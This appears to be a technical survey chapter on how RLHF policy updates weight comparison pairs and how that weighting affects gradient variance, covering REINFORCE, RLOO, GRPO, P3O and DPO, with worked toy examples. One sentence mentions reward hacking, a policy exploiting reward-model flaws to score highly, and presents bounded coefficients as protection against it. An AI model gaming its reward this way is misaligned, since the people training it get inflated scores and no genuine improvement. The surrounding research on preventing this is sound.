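# Variance and Pair Weighting in Policy Updates from a Learned Reward Model

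## Reward models, comparison pairs and policy gradients

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Most people find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to write a good one. RLHF turns many such choices into a numerical reward, then updates the model so that its answers earn a higher reward. The method became widely known with ChatGPT, and Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls it an important tool for deploying the latest machine learning systems. Each update is estimated from a limited number of sampled answers, so it is partly noise. The amount of noise depends heavily on the weight given to each answer, or each pair of answers, in the update.

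### From two responses to an updated policy

A language model generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one. Given a prompt $x$ and the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary and randomly draws the next token according to those probabilities. The probability of a whole response $y$ is the product of its tokens' probabilities. We write it as $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, where $\theta$ is the model's parameters. The policy is the language model viewed as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt.

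In the usual procedure, as described by Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) in *Direct Preference Optimization*, developers first fine-tune a pretrained model on good example answers. The model then generates two responses to each of many prompts, and human labelers mark the one they prefer. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a student who asks how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. One response is a draft of a polite apology with a new deadline, and the other is "Just say you were busy and didn't have time." The two responses and the label form a comparison pair.

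From a large set of comparison pairs the developers fit a reward model, a network that gives any response a single number, its reward. They usually build it from a language model by adding one linear layer that reads the final hidden state and outputs the number. The last stage is reinforcement learning. The policy generates fresh responses, the reward model scores them, and an optimizer changes $\theta$ to raise the expected score while keeping the policy near a frozen copy of its starting point, the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

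$$\max_\theta \;\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

The second expectation is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two policies, and $\beta$ sets how heavily it is penalised. Developers include the penalty because the reward model is reliable only on text resembling the responses in its training pairs, and because the policy can otherwise collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. They often subtract the penalty from the reward and treat the result as a single reward. The penalty has become less common as training has shifted towards tasks with checkable answers. Lambert notes that many implementations switch it off for these tasks.

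### The Bradley-Terry model

Fitting a reward model takes some rule that connects rewards to choices. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, which makes the probability of preferring one response a function of the reward gap alone:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Equal rewards give a probability of one half, a gap of 1 gives about 0.73, and a gap of 3 gives about 0.95. Zeng and colleagues derive the formula by assuming that the labeler perceives each response's reward plus a random error and picks the response with the larger total. If the errors are independent and follow the standard Gumbel distribution, the choice probability is exactly the logistic function of the reward gap. Labelers will therefore sometimes prefer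 the response with the lower reward, most often when the two rewards are close.

Training is maximum likelihood. Write $y_w$ for the preferred response, $y_l$ for the other, and $\phi$ for the reward model's parameters. The loss on one pair is

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)$$

The loss is about 0.13 for a pair that the reward model ranks correctly by a gap of 2, 0.69 for a tie, and 2.13 for a pair it ranks wrongly by the same gap.

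The loss depends only on the gap between the two responses' rewards, so adding the same constant to both doesn't change it, even if the constant differs from prompt to prompt. Rafailov and colleagues therefore treat two reward functions as equivalent when they differ by some function $f(x)$ of the prompt. They show that equivalent reward functions imply the same preference probabilities and the same optimal policy under the KL-penalised objective. The optimal policy is the same because $f(x)$ adds the same amount to every policy's expected reward.

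Comparisons therefore don't determine where zero lies on the reward scale. Zeng and colleagues point out that fixing the reward of one reference response is enough to make the rewards unique, and developers often shift the rewards to average zero. Without such a convention, a reward of 10 for a response to one prompt and 2 for a response to another is no evidence that the first response is better. The choice of zero doesn't change the optimal policy, but it does affect an update computed from a handful of samples, as a small example below will show.

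### The score-function gradient

To raise the expected reward by gradient ascent, an optimizer needs its derivative with respect to $\theta$. The obvious route, differentiating the reward of a sampled response, fails because text is discrete. Suppose the policy is about to draw "yes" or "no". A tiny change in $\theta$ shifts the two probabilities slightly, but the drawn token either stays exactly as it was or flips to the other one. There is no small change in the text for a derivative to measure. (With a continuous variable such as a Gaussian, one can write the sample as a smooth function of $\theta$ and some independent noise, and differentiate that function. This is the pathwise gradient.)

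The expected reward is nevertheless smooth in $\theta$, since the probabilities are. One could in principle sum over all responses, but with a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, the size Llama 3 uses, there are more than $10^{510}$ responses of length 100. What an optimizer needs is an expression that it can estimate by sampling. For one prompt, and leaving the KL penalty aside for a moment, the derivation takes three steps:

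$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}[r(x,y)] = \sum_y r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

$$= \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

$$= \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\, s(x,y)\big], \qquad s(x,y) = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

The first line moves the derivative inside the sum, where it acts only on the probabilities. The second uses the chain rule for the logarithm, $\nabla \pi = \pi \nabla \log \pi$, which puts a factor of $\pi_\theta$ back in front of every term, so the sum becomes an average over the policy's own responses. The score vector $s$ points in the direction in parameter space that makes the response more likely. The log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens, so its score vector is also a sum over tokens.

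The policy gradient can be estimated by sampling a response, computing its reward, and multiplying its score vector by that reward. In reinforcement learning, this is called the REINFORCE estimator, after a 1992 paper by Williams. *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (Mohamed, Rosca and colleagues, 2019) traces the idea to several groups in the 1960s. The estimator works for both discrete and continuous variables and requires only the reward's value.

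One property of the score vector matters throughout. Its average under the policy is zero, because

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}[s(x,y)] = \sum_y \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

Adding a constant to every reward for a prompt therefore doesn't change the expected update, which is consistent with comparisons determining rewards only up to a constant for each prompt. The derivation assumed that the reward does not depend on $\theta$, but it does once developers include the KL penalty in the reward. Differentiating the penalty directly produces an extra term, $-\beta s$, which averages to zero because $s$ does, so the expected update is unchanged.

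### Three gradients that share a name

The phrase "reward-model gradient" can refer to three different derivatives, and confusing them makes the literature hard to follow.

One is the gradient that trains the reward model. It is a derivative with respect to $\phi$, and the policy's parameters do not appear in it. With $d$ for the reward gap $r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)$, the gradient of the Bradley-Terry loss on one pair is

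$$\nabla_\phi \mathcal{L} = (\sigma(d) - 1)\, \nabla_\phi \big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)$$

The factor in front is close to $-1$ when the reward model strongly prefers the wrong response and close to zero when it strongly prefers the right one. Ideally, that factor would determine the size of each pair's update. Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025) found in *When Distance Distracts* that the other factor, which scales with the distance between the network's internal representations of the two responses, often matters more. Among pairs with nearly the same prediction error, gradient size rose steadily with that distance. Reasoning pairs, where a correct solution and a flawed one can look almost identical, received the weakest updates. Dividing out the distance improved reward models by over 5% on the reasoning part of RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models.

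A policy gradient that uses the reward model's output as a multiplier is the derivative from the previous section, taken with respect to $\theta$. The reward model is frozen, and its output is a number that multiplies the score vector. *REAL* (2026), on training language models as judges, describes the reward as a scalar weighting factor, and *Learning to Present* (2026), which trains an agent to make slides, stresses that the reward is "never differentiated through". The formula would be the same if the reward came from a person with a scoresheet or a program that runs unit tests. PPO, RLOO and GRPO, described below, all use the reward this way.

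The remaining sense is the derivative of the reward with respect to the reward model's input, carried back by the chain rule to whatever produced that input. This derivative uses far more of what the network has learned than a single reward value does, but it can't pass through sampled tokens because they are discrete. *Entropy Aware Reward Guidance for Diffusion Language Model Alignment* (2026) gets around this by feeding the reward model a differentiable substitute for the sampled tokens, and is one of several approaches that backpropagate through the reward model.

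### Bias, variance and the signal-to-noise ratio

An estimator is a rule that turns random samples into a guess at a fixed quantity. Here the quantity is the true gradient $g$, and the guess $\hat g$ is the average of $r(x,y)\,s(x,y)$ over a batch of sampled responses.

The bias of a gradient estimator $\hat g$ is the difference between its average estimate over many repetitions and the true gradient $g$, or $\mathbb{E}[\hat g] - g$. REINFORCE is unbiased if the responses are sampled from the current policy. Here $g$ is the gradient of the expected reward as measured by the reward model, so an unbiased estimator does not correct the reward model's errors about what people want.

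Its gradient variance is the expected squared distance of the guess from its own mean,

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat g) = \mathbb{E}\big[\lVert \hat g - \mathbb{E}[\hat g] \rVert^2\big]$$

which equals the trace of the covariance matrix, that is, the sum of the variances of all the individual coordinates. Variance matters because the optimizer takes a step along $\hat g$ and never gets to see $g$. Mohamed and colleagues note that lower variance permits larger steps and can so shorten training.

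A variance of 5 means little until one knows how large the true gradient is. The signal-to-noise ratio makes the comparison. *RAGEN-2* (2026), which deals with reasoning collapse in reinforcement learning for agents, defines it for an unbiased estimator as

$$\mathrm{SNR} = \frac{\lVert g \rVert}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(\hat g)}}$$

When the ratio of $\lVert g \rVert$ to the square root of the variance is below 1, the typical error is longer than the gradient. Some authors instead report the variance divided by $\lVert g \rVert^2$, which is this ratio inverted and squared.

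A toy policy with two responses, A and B, and a single parameter $\theta$ illustrates this. Let the probability of A be $\sigma(\theta)$ and set $\theta = 0$, so each response has probability 0.5. The score is then $0.5$ for A and $-0.5$ for B. If A has a reward of 1 and B has a reward of 0, a single sample gives a gradient estimate of 0.5 or 0 with equal probability. The mean of the estimate is 0.25, which is the true gradient. Its variance is 0.0625, and its signal-to-noise ratio is 1.

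Adding 10 to both rewards only moves the arbitrary zero point of the reward scale, so it changes neither the comparisons nor the true gradient. But a single sample now yields 5.5 or $-5$. The mean is still 0.25, while the variance has grown 441-fold to about 27.6 and the signal-to-noise ratio has dropped to 0.05. Half the time, the update pushes hard towards the worse response because that response was drawn and its reward was positive. The oldest remedy is to subtract a baseline, a number chosen to undo such an offset.

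The other remedy is to draw more samples. If one sample has variance $V$, the average of $B$ independent samples has variance $V/B$. *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (2018) uses this rule as its starting point for choosing batch sizes. The signal-to-noise ratio grows only with the square root of $B$, so halving the typical error takes four times as many responses. In the toy example, matching one sample with the original rewards would take 441 samples with the shifted ones. The rule applies only if the samples are independent, and samples that share something, such as a prompt, also share whatever noise comes with it.

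*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measured the effect in a small language model on grade-school mathematics problems. The experiment fixed a batch of 64 prompts, repeatedly drew subsets of responses to them and compared the resulting gradients. For all three training methods tested, the variance relative to the squared gradient fell as the number of responses per prompt rose. The rewards came from right-or-wrong checks rather than a learned reward model, but the averaging argument applies regardless of the multiplier's source.

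A batch size that is adequate early in training may be too small later. Han and Yang (2026), in *Non-Uniform Noise-to-Signal Ratio in the REINFORCE Policy-Gradient Estimator*, computed the noise-to-signal ratio exactly for control problems with linear or polynomial dynamics. They found that it typically grows as the policy nears its optimum, in some cases without limit. One cause is general: the true gradient shrinks to zero at an optimum, but the noise need not. The other is specific to their Gaussian policies, whose score vectors grow as the policy becomes more certain of its action. A language model's score vectors stay bounded with respect to its logits, so the unlimited growth may not carry over.

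### Four algorithms in brief

Four methods are common in work on RLHF. Three of them multiply score vectors by an advantage, which is the reward minus a baseline, and differ mainly in how they compute the advantage.

- PPO (proximal policy optimization) trains a second network to supply the baseline, and limits how far the policy can move on each batch by clipping the ratio of new to old probabilities.
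- RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out) samples several responses to each prompt and uses the average reward of the others as the baseline for each.
- GRPO (group relative policy optimization) also compares several responses to one prompt, subtracting their mean reward and then dividing by the standard deviation of their rewards.
- DPO (direct preference optimization) skips the separate reward model and fits the policy straight to the comparison pairs, with a Bradley-Terry loss in which $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ takes the place of the reward.

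## The policy update written as a sum over pairs

RLOO and GRPO compute advantages by comparing responses to the same prompt, and their updates can be rewritten algebraically as sums over pairs of responses. In that form, RLOO, GRPO and DPO all push the policy along the same kind of vector but differ in the number that multiplies it.

### Half the reward gap times the contrast direction

Take two independent responses $y_1$ and $y_2$ from the current policy to the same prompt, with rewards $r_1, r_2$ and score vectors $s_1, s_2$. The contrast direction is $s_1 - s_2$. It is the gradient of $\log\big(\pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x)/\pi_\theta(y_2 \mid x)\big)$, so a small step along it makes $y_1$ more likely relative to $y_2$. (It does not guarantee that $y_1$ becomes more likely in absolute terms. If the two score vectors point in much the same direction and $s_2$ is longer, both probabilities can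 fall.)

The pairwise estimator multiplies the contrast direction by half the reward gap:

$$\hat g_{\text{pair}} = \tfrac12\,(r_1 - r_2)(s_1 - s_2)$$

Multiplying out the brackets shows that it is an unbiased estimate of the policy gradient $g$:

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat g_{\text{pair}}] = \tfrac12\big(\mathbb{E}[r_1 s_1] + \mathbb{E}[r_2 s_2]\big) - \tfrac12\big(\mathbb{E}[r_1 s_2] + \mathbb{E}[r_2 s_1]\big)$$

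Each expectation in the left bracket is REINFORCE on a single response, so it equals $g$. In the right bracket, each reward multiplies the score vector of the other response. The responses are independent, so each expectation factors, as in $\mathbb{E}[r_1 s_2] = \mathbb{E}[r_1]\,\mathbb{E}[s_2]$, and is zero because the score vector averages to zero under the policy. This leaves $\tfrac12(g + g) = g$.

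Swapping the two responses flips the sign of both brackets and leaves their product unchanged, so their order doesn't matter. The signed multiplier $\tfrac12(r_1 - r_2)$ is the pair coefficient. Its absolute value, the pair weight, scales the update, which always pushes towards the response with the higher reward.

The proof requires the responses to come from the policy being updated, because otherwise the score vectors do not average to zero. It also requires the two responses to be independent. If someone picks them after looking at their rewards, they are no longer independent and the cross terms may not vanish.

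### Rewards of 11 and 10

The toy policy from the previous section, with the shifted rewards of 11 for A and 10 for B, shows how much the pairwise form can save. The score vectors are $+0.5$ and $-0.5$, the true gradient is 0.25, and REINFORCE on one response has a variance of 27.56. A fair comparison gives both methods two responses:

| Responses drawn | Probability | Average of two REINFORCE estimates | Pairwise estimate |
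|---|---|---|---|
| A and A | 0.25 | 5.5 | 0 |
| One of each | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| B and B | 0.25 | −5 | 0 |
| **Mean** | | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| **Variance** | | 13.78 | 0.0625 |

Both columns have the right mean, but the variance of the pairwise estimate is about 220 times smaller.

The pairwise estimator has lower variance because it removes the offset that the two rewards share. Each reward is 10 plus a remainder of 1 or 0. In the REINFORCE average, the 10 multiplies $(s_1 + s_2)/2$, which is zero on average but equals $+0.5$ or $-0.5$ whenever the two draws coincide. This adds noise of $5$ or $-5$ to the estimate. The pairwise estimator subtracts the rewards before multiplying by the score vectors, so the 10 cancels. When both draws are A, they give no information about whether A is better than B, and the pairwise estimate is zero.

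The pairwise estimator removes the offset, but it doesn't always have the lowest variance. If the reward scale put B at 0 and A at 1, the two-sample REINFORCE average would have a variance of 0.031, half that of the pairwise estimator. The pairwise variance is 0.0625 wherever the zero lies, which is useful because comparisons don't determine the zero.

### From one pair to a group

A group of $G$ responses to one prompt contains $G(G-1)/2$ pairs, and the natural estimator averages the pairwise estimate over all of them. Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization*, prove that this average is exactly the leave-one-out estimator that RLOO uses. Their proof starts from the leave-one-out form, in which each response's baseline is the mean reward of the others. Subtracting a mean is the same as averaging the differences, so

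$$\frac1G \sum_{i} s_i \Big( r_i - \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \neq i} r_j \Big) = \frac{1}{G(G-1)} \sum_{i} \sum_{j \neq i} s_i\,(r_i - r_j)$$

Every pair appears twice in the double sum, once as $s_i(r_i - r_j)$ and once as $s_j(r_j - r_i)$. Together these make $(r_i - r_j)(s_i - s_j)$, and the sum becomes

$$\binom{G}{2}^{-1} \sum_{i<j} \tfrac12\,(r_i - r_j)(s_i - s_j)$$

Each term is unbiased, so the average over all pairs is too. Statisticians call such an average a U-statistic. The sample variance is another example, since it equals the average of $\tfrac12(x_i - x_j)^2$ over all pairs. By the same algebra, the leave-one-out estimator is the sample covariance between the reward and the score vector. This matches the policy gradient $\mathbb{E}[r s]$, which is also a covariance when $s$ has mean zero.

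The pairwise form is a way to interpret the update, which can be computed without looping over pairs. Eight responses form 28 pairs, but computing the update requires only eight score vectors, each multiplied by its response's advantage.

Nor do 28 pairs reduce the noise as 28 independent pairs would, because each response appears in seven of them. Gong, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning*, give the exact variance. For a single prompt it is

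$$\frac{c_2}{G} + \frac{c_3}{G(G-1)}$$

Here $c_2$ is the variance that one response would contribute if the baseline were the policy's true mean reward, and $c_3$ accounts for the extra noise from estimating that mean with a few other responses. In the toy example the true mean is 10.5. With that baseline, A and B both give an estimate of exactly 0.25, so $c_2 = 0$, while $c_3 = 0.125$. The formula gives a variance of 0.0625 for two responses, matching the table, and about 0.01 for four. For a real policy, $c_2$ is almost always above zero, so for large groups the variance falls in proportion to $1/G$, as it does for independent responses.

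Many implementations subtract the mean reward of the whole group, which includes the response's own reward. Gong and colleagues note that this multiplies the expected gradient by $(G-1)/G$. This halves the expected update for a group of two and shrinks it by under 2% for a group of 64, and a higher learning rate compensates. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which rescales every pair coefficient in the group by the same factor.

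### Pairwise PPO and reward offsets

Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization*, built an early RLHF algorithm, P3O, on the pairwise gradient. They derived the formula differently, by taking the policy gradient with the expected reward as its baseline, writing that expectation as an average over a second response, and averaging over the two orderings. The result is half the reward gap times the contrast direction. P3O also reuses responses from a slightly older copy of the policy, so it multiplies each pair's term by the importance ratios of both responses.

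Wu and colleagues argue for working in pairs on the grounds of invariance. A reward model trained with the Bradley-Terry loss has an arbitrary offset $\delta(x)$ for each prompt. They call an algorithm invariant if, for the same prompts and responses, adding such an offset leaves its updates unchanged. P3O is invariant because the offset cancels in $r_1 - r_2$. They prove that PPO is not invariant. Its advantage is the reward minus the output of a value network, which starts from the same weights whichever reward function is used. For the advantages to agree, the network's output would have to shift by exactly $\delta(x)$ on every prompt. Until the network learns this shift, the offset affects the policy update. PPO can therefore train different policies from two reward models that contain the same information about people's preferences.

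The proof is sound, but it does not show how much harm the offset does. A value network can learn a constant shift quickly, and developers often normalise rewards anyway. Offsets that vary by prompt are harder to learn because the network has to predict each one from the prompt. The invariance covers only shifts, so doubling all the rewards would double the P3O update. However, the Bradley-Terry loss fixes the scale, since reward gaps of 1 and 2 imply different choice probabilities.

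Wu and colleagues tested P3O on summarising Reddit posts and on Anthropic's dialogue data about helpful and harmless answers, with policies of one and six billion parameters. They compared algorithms by the reward reached at a given KL divergence from the starting model. In summarisation, a version of DPO that trained on fresh responses scored by the reward model diverged 25% more than P3O to reach the same reward. In dialogue, with GPT-4 as judge, P3O's answers beat PPO's in 57.0% of comparisons and the supervised starting model's in 69.3%. DPO's answers beat P3O's in 49.5% of comparisons when the reward model scored them and 45.4% when GPT-4 judged them.

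They also tried two ways of limiting the size of each step. One clips each response's importance ratio separately, as PPO does. The other clips the pair jointly, stopping the update once $\log\big(\pi_\theta(y_1)/\pi_\theta(y_2)\big)$ has moved more than a set distance from its value under the older policy. Joint clipping was more stable, and the head-to-head results above use it.

These experiments don't isolate the effect of invariance, because P3O also drops the value network and treats the whole response as one action, whereas PPO assigns a separate advantage to each token. *A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF* (Xu, Zuo and colleagues, 2025) criticizes both P3O and DPO for treating the response as one action. When every token in a response shares one multiplier, a wrong step in a long answer is penalized no more than the sentences around it. The paper's pairwise PPO keeps the value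 network and the token-level advantages. Its reward is the probability that the policy's response beats a fixed reference answer, so any offset still cancels. But the reference answer does not come from the policy and contributes no score vector, so the update acts on one response alone rather than along a contrast direction.

### The DPO gradient

DPO arrives at the contrast direction without a policy gradient. Rafailov and colleagues start from the policy that maximises expected reward minus the KL penalty, which has a closed form:

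$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The optimal policy is the reference policy with each response's probability scaled up or down according to its reward. $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

$Z(x)$ is a sum over all possible responses, which has too many terms to compute. But it depends only on the prompt, so its contribution cancels when we subtract the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. The remaining term is the implicit reward, $\hat r(x,y) = \beta \log\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$, which DPO uses in the Bradley-Terry loss.

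The loss on one pair is $-\log \sigma(m)$, where $m = \hat r(x,y_w) - \hat r(x,y_l)$ is the implicit margin. The reference policy is frozen, so the gradient of an implicit reward is $\beta$ times the score vector, and the chain rule gives

$$-\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = \beta\,\sigma(-m)\,(s_w - s_l)$$

This is the contrast direction again, now with a pair weight of $\beta\,\sigma(-m)$, which shrinks as the policy comes to favour the preferred response. The expression contains no reward, so the label determines the sign of the pair's contribution and the policy's own margin $m$ determines its weight.

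The reward gap reappears after averaging over the label. Suppose the labels follow the reward model, so that $y_1$ wins with probability $p = \sigma(r_1 - r_2)$. Let $q = \sigma(\hat r_1 - \hat r_2)$ be the corresponding probability implied by the policy. If $y_1$ wins, the coefficient on $s_1 - s_2$ is $\beta(1 - q)$. If $y_2$ wins, the pair pushes the other way and the coefficient is $-\beta q$. The expected coefficient is

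$$p \cdot \beta(1-q) - (1-p)\cdot \beta q = \beta\,(p - q)$$

On average, DPO updates the policy on each pair until its implied preference $q$ matches the true preference $p$. At the start of training the policy equals the reference, so both implicit rewards are zero, $q$ is one half, and the expected coefficient is $\beta(p - 0.5)$. If the reward gap is 1, $p$ is 0.73 and the coefficient starts at $0.23\beta$. It falls to zero as $q$ approaches 0.73 and turns negative if $q$ rises above that.

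A single recorded label never produces this balance, since its coefficient is either $\beta(1-q)$ or $-\beta q$ and neither is zero. Training on the probability instead of the label gives $\beta(p-q)$ directly and removes the noise of the random label. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) compares the multiplier $1 - q$ for a binary label with $p - q$ for a soft one. In that comparison the binary label always marks the likelier winner, so DPO keeps increasing $q$ until it reaches 1. The paper also objects to $p - q$ because, when two responses are equally good and $p$ is 0.5, the update still equalizes their implicit rewards, although this does not improve the quality of what the policy produces. Equalizing them does keep the policy near the reference, which is the purpose of the KL penalty.

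### Preference probabilities and reward gaps

At the start of training, the policy gradient and DPO multiply the same contrast direction by different functions of the reward gap:

| Reward gap $r_1 - r_2$ | Policy gradient, $\tfrac12(r_1 - r_2)$ | DPO, $p - 0.5$ (times $\beta$) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.231 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.453 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.500 |

For small gaps the two columns are proportional, because $\sigma(z) \approx 0.5 + z/4$ near zero, so changing the learning rate would turn one update into the other. For large gaps they are no longer proportional. The linear coefficient grows without limit, so one pair with an extreme reward can dominate a batch. The coefficient $p - 0.5$ never exceeds one half, so a gap of 10 gets barely more weight than a gap of 5.

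An update with the coefficient $p - 0.5$ gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient of a win probability rather than of expected reward. This is the probability that the policy's response beats a response to the same prompt from a frozen copy of the current policy. Its gradient is $\mathbb{E}[p\,s_1]$, which equals $\mathbb{E}[(p - 0.5)\,s_1]$ because the score vector averages to zero. Averaging over the two orderings gives $\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}[(p - 0.5)(s_1 - s_2)]$. The probability coefficient therefore trains the policy to win often, by any margin, while the linear coefficient trains it to raise its average score. Xu and colleagues, whose reward is also a win probability, see the flattening as protection against reward hacking, in which a policy exploits flaws in the reward model to get very high scores.

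Later in training, the KL penalty matters too. Developers often include it in the reward, which changes the policy-gradient coefficient to $\tfrac12\big[(r_1 - r_2) - (\hat r_1 - \hat r_2)\big]$. DPO's expected coefficient is $\beta\big[\sigma(r_1 - r_2) - \sigma(\hat r_1 - \hat r_2)\big]$. Both reach zero when the implicit rewards reproduce the true reward gap. Before then, DPO's coefficient is roughly proportional to the difference between the true and implicit gaps multiplied by the slope of the logistic function, $\sigma'(\hat r_1 - \hat r_2)$, which is small for pairs that the policy already separates widely.

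A suitable choice of pairs can cancel that factor. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) analyses a sampler called PILAF, which takes some pairs from the current policy and others from two altered copies, one that exaggerates the policy's departures from the reference and one that shrinks them. Pairs with a wide implicit gap then appear more often, in proportion to $1/\sigma'$, which cancels the slope. Shi and colleagues prove that the gradient of DPO on such pairs approximates the gradient of the KL-penalised reward objective, with an error term that depends on the squared difference between the true and implicit gaps. They warn that this term can slow convergence or even make training diverge when rewards span a wide range or the policy fits them poorly.

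Ordinary DPO has no such sampler. Its pairs come from a fixed dataset, usually of responses from the reference policy. Su, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Reveal the Mystery of DPO*, compare the DPO loss with one that matches $q$ to $p$ on pairs from the current policy. The losses differ by two terms. One vanishes only when the current policy equals the one that produced the data, and the other measures how uncertain the labels are on the current policy's responses. Their conclusion that DPO aims at a different policy from the one its derivation implies seems too strong as a general claim, because the expected loss on every pair is lowest at $q = p$, however often the pair occurs. A policy that can match all the preferences at once therefore has the same optimum under either set of pairs, provided the data cover the responses. Shi and colleagues prove that DPO and two-stage RLHF reach the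 same performance with unlimited data and models flexible enough to represent the true reward and the optimal policy. The source of the pairs matters when the policy can fit some pairs better only by fitting others worse, and Shi and colleagues construct such a case in which DPO performs strictly worse than two-stage RLHF.

### Summing over selected pairs

Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, a report from Google DeepMind, use $p - 0.5$ as the multiplier throughout training. Their algorithm updates the reward model and the policy in alternation as new preference labels arrive. For an ordered pair of responses $(y, y')$, the policy update is

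$$\Big(p(y \succ y') - \tfrac12 + \epsilon\Big)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \;-\; \beta \sum_{\ell} \nabla_\theta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\bar\pi_\ell \,\|\, \pi_{\theta,\ell}\big)$$

Here $p$ comes from the current reward model. The sum over the token positions $\ell$ of $y$ penalises the distance between the policy's next-token probabilities and those of $\bar\pi$, an "anchor" whose parameters are a moving average of the policy's. The paper calls the small positive constant $\epsilon$ an affirmative nudge.

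The formula multiplies the score vector of only one response, but the algorithm uses every pair in both orders. Reversing the order changes the sign of $p - \tfrac12$ and leaves $\epsilon$ alone, so apart from the KL terms each pair contributes

$$\big(p - \tfrac12\big)(s_1 - s_2) + \epsilon\,(s_1 + s_2)$$

The left-hand term is the contrast direction multiplied by DPO's starting coefficient, without the factor $\beta$. In DPO the coefficient shrinks as $q$ approaches $p$, but here it stays at $p - \tfrac12$, and the pull towards the anchor limits how far the policy moves.

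The nudge raises the log-probability of both responses, including the worse one. If the responses were plain samples from the policy, it would average to zero and only add noise. In practice, without the nudge, performance improved for a number of batches and then collapsed, which Asghari and colleagues say also happens with earlier online methods. Stopping early or lowering the learning rate avoided the collapse but gave worse results than the nudge, which they offer as an empirical fix. The nudge may help because they sample each token of a candidate response from the five most likely tokens. Under that truncated sampling, the average score vector of a token is the gradient of the log of the five tokens' combined probability. The nudge would then steadily move probability towards tokens that are already likely under the policy and away from the long tail of unlikely ones.

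For each prompt in a batch of 64, the algorithm samples 16 responses and uses only two of the possible pairs: the pair it sent for labelling, and the pair made of the responses with the highest and lowest estimated rewards. For a further 64 prompts, it also samples 16 responses per prompt, but pairs the highest with the lowest and the second-highest with the second-lowest. It sums the gradients over prompts and pairs, clips the sum, and passes the result to the AdamW optimizer. The clipping limits the size of the total step rather than acting on individual pairs, and it is unrelated to PPO's clipping of probability ratios.

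Choosing pairs by their rewards breaks the independence that the unbiasedness proof relies on. In the toy example, 16 responses almost always include at least one A and one B, so the extreme pair, with the linear coefficient, gives an estimate of 0.5 almost every time. The variance is close to zero, but the mean is twice the true gradient. This only doubles the step when there are two possible responses, but with many it can also change the direction, because responses with middling rewards rarely enter the update.

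The main result is that the full algorithm, with fewer than 20,000 labels, matched standard offline RLHF with 200,000, a more than tenfold gain in label efficiency. The policy was a Gemma model with nine billion parameters, scored by how often its answers beat those of the supervised starting model on 1,000 held-out prompts. Asghari and colleagues fit a two-parameter curve to each method's results and extrapolate far beyond the data to estimate that the full algorithm with a million labels would match offline RLHF with a billion, a thousandfold gain. The labels came from a simulator, a larger reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro that turns its rewards into choices by the Bradley-Terry formula. Human labelers may not follow that formula as closely, and the same simulator judged the final answers.

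The tenfold gain also doesn't show that $p - \tfrac12$ is a better coefficient than the reward gap, because the offline baseline used $p - \tfrac12$ too, on one random pair per prompt in both orders. The full algorithm differed from the baseline by continuing to update both models as labels came in, adding the nudge, training on high-contrast pairs, and requesting labels for the pairs where an ensemble of reward estimates disagreed most about which response would win.

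## The weight on each pair and the size of the update

DPO's pair weight, $\beta\,\sigma(-m)$, comes from its logistic loss. Researchers have proposed many other losses on the implicit margin $m$. All of them move the policy along the contrast direction $s_w - s_l$, but they differ in the weight they give a pair at each value of $m$.

### The derivative of the loss

Write $\Delta$ for a pair's log-ratio difference, which is the implicit margin without its factor of $\beta$, so that $m = \beta\Delta$. The gradient of $\Delta$ is the contrast direction, so a gradient-descent step on any loss $f(m)$ follows

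$$-\nabla_\theta f(m) = -\beta f'(m)\,(s_w - s_l)$$

The pair weight is therefore the size of the loss's derivative, $|f'(m)|$, times $\beta$. The pair moves the policy towards the preferred response where the loss falls as $m$ grows, and away from it where the loss rises.

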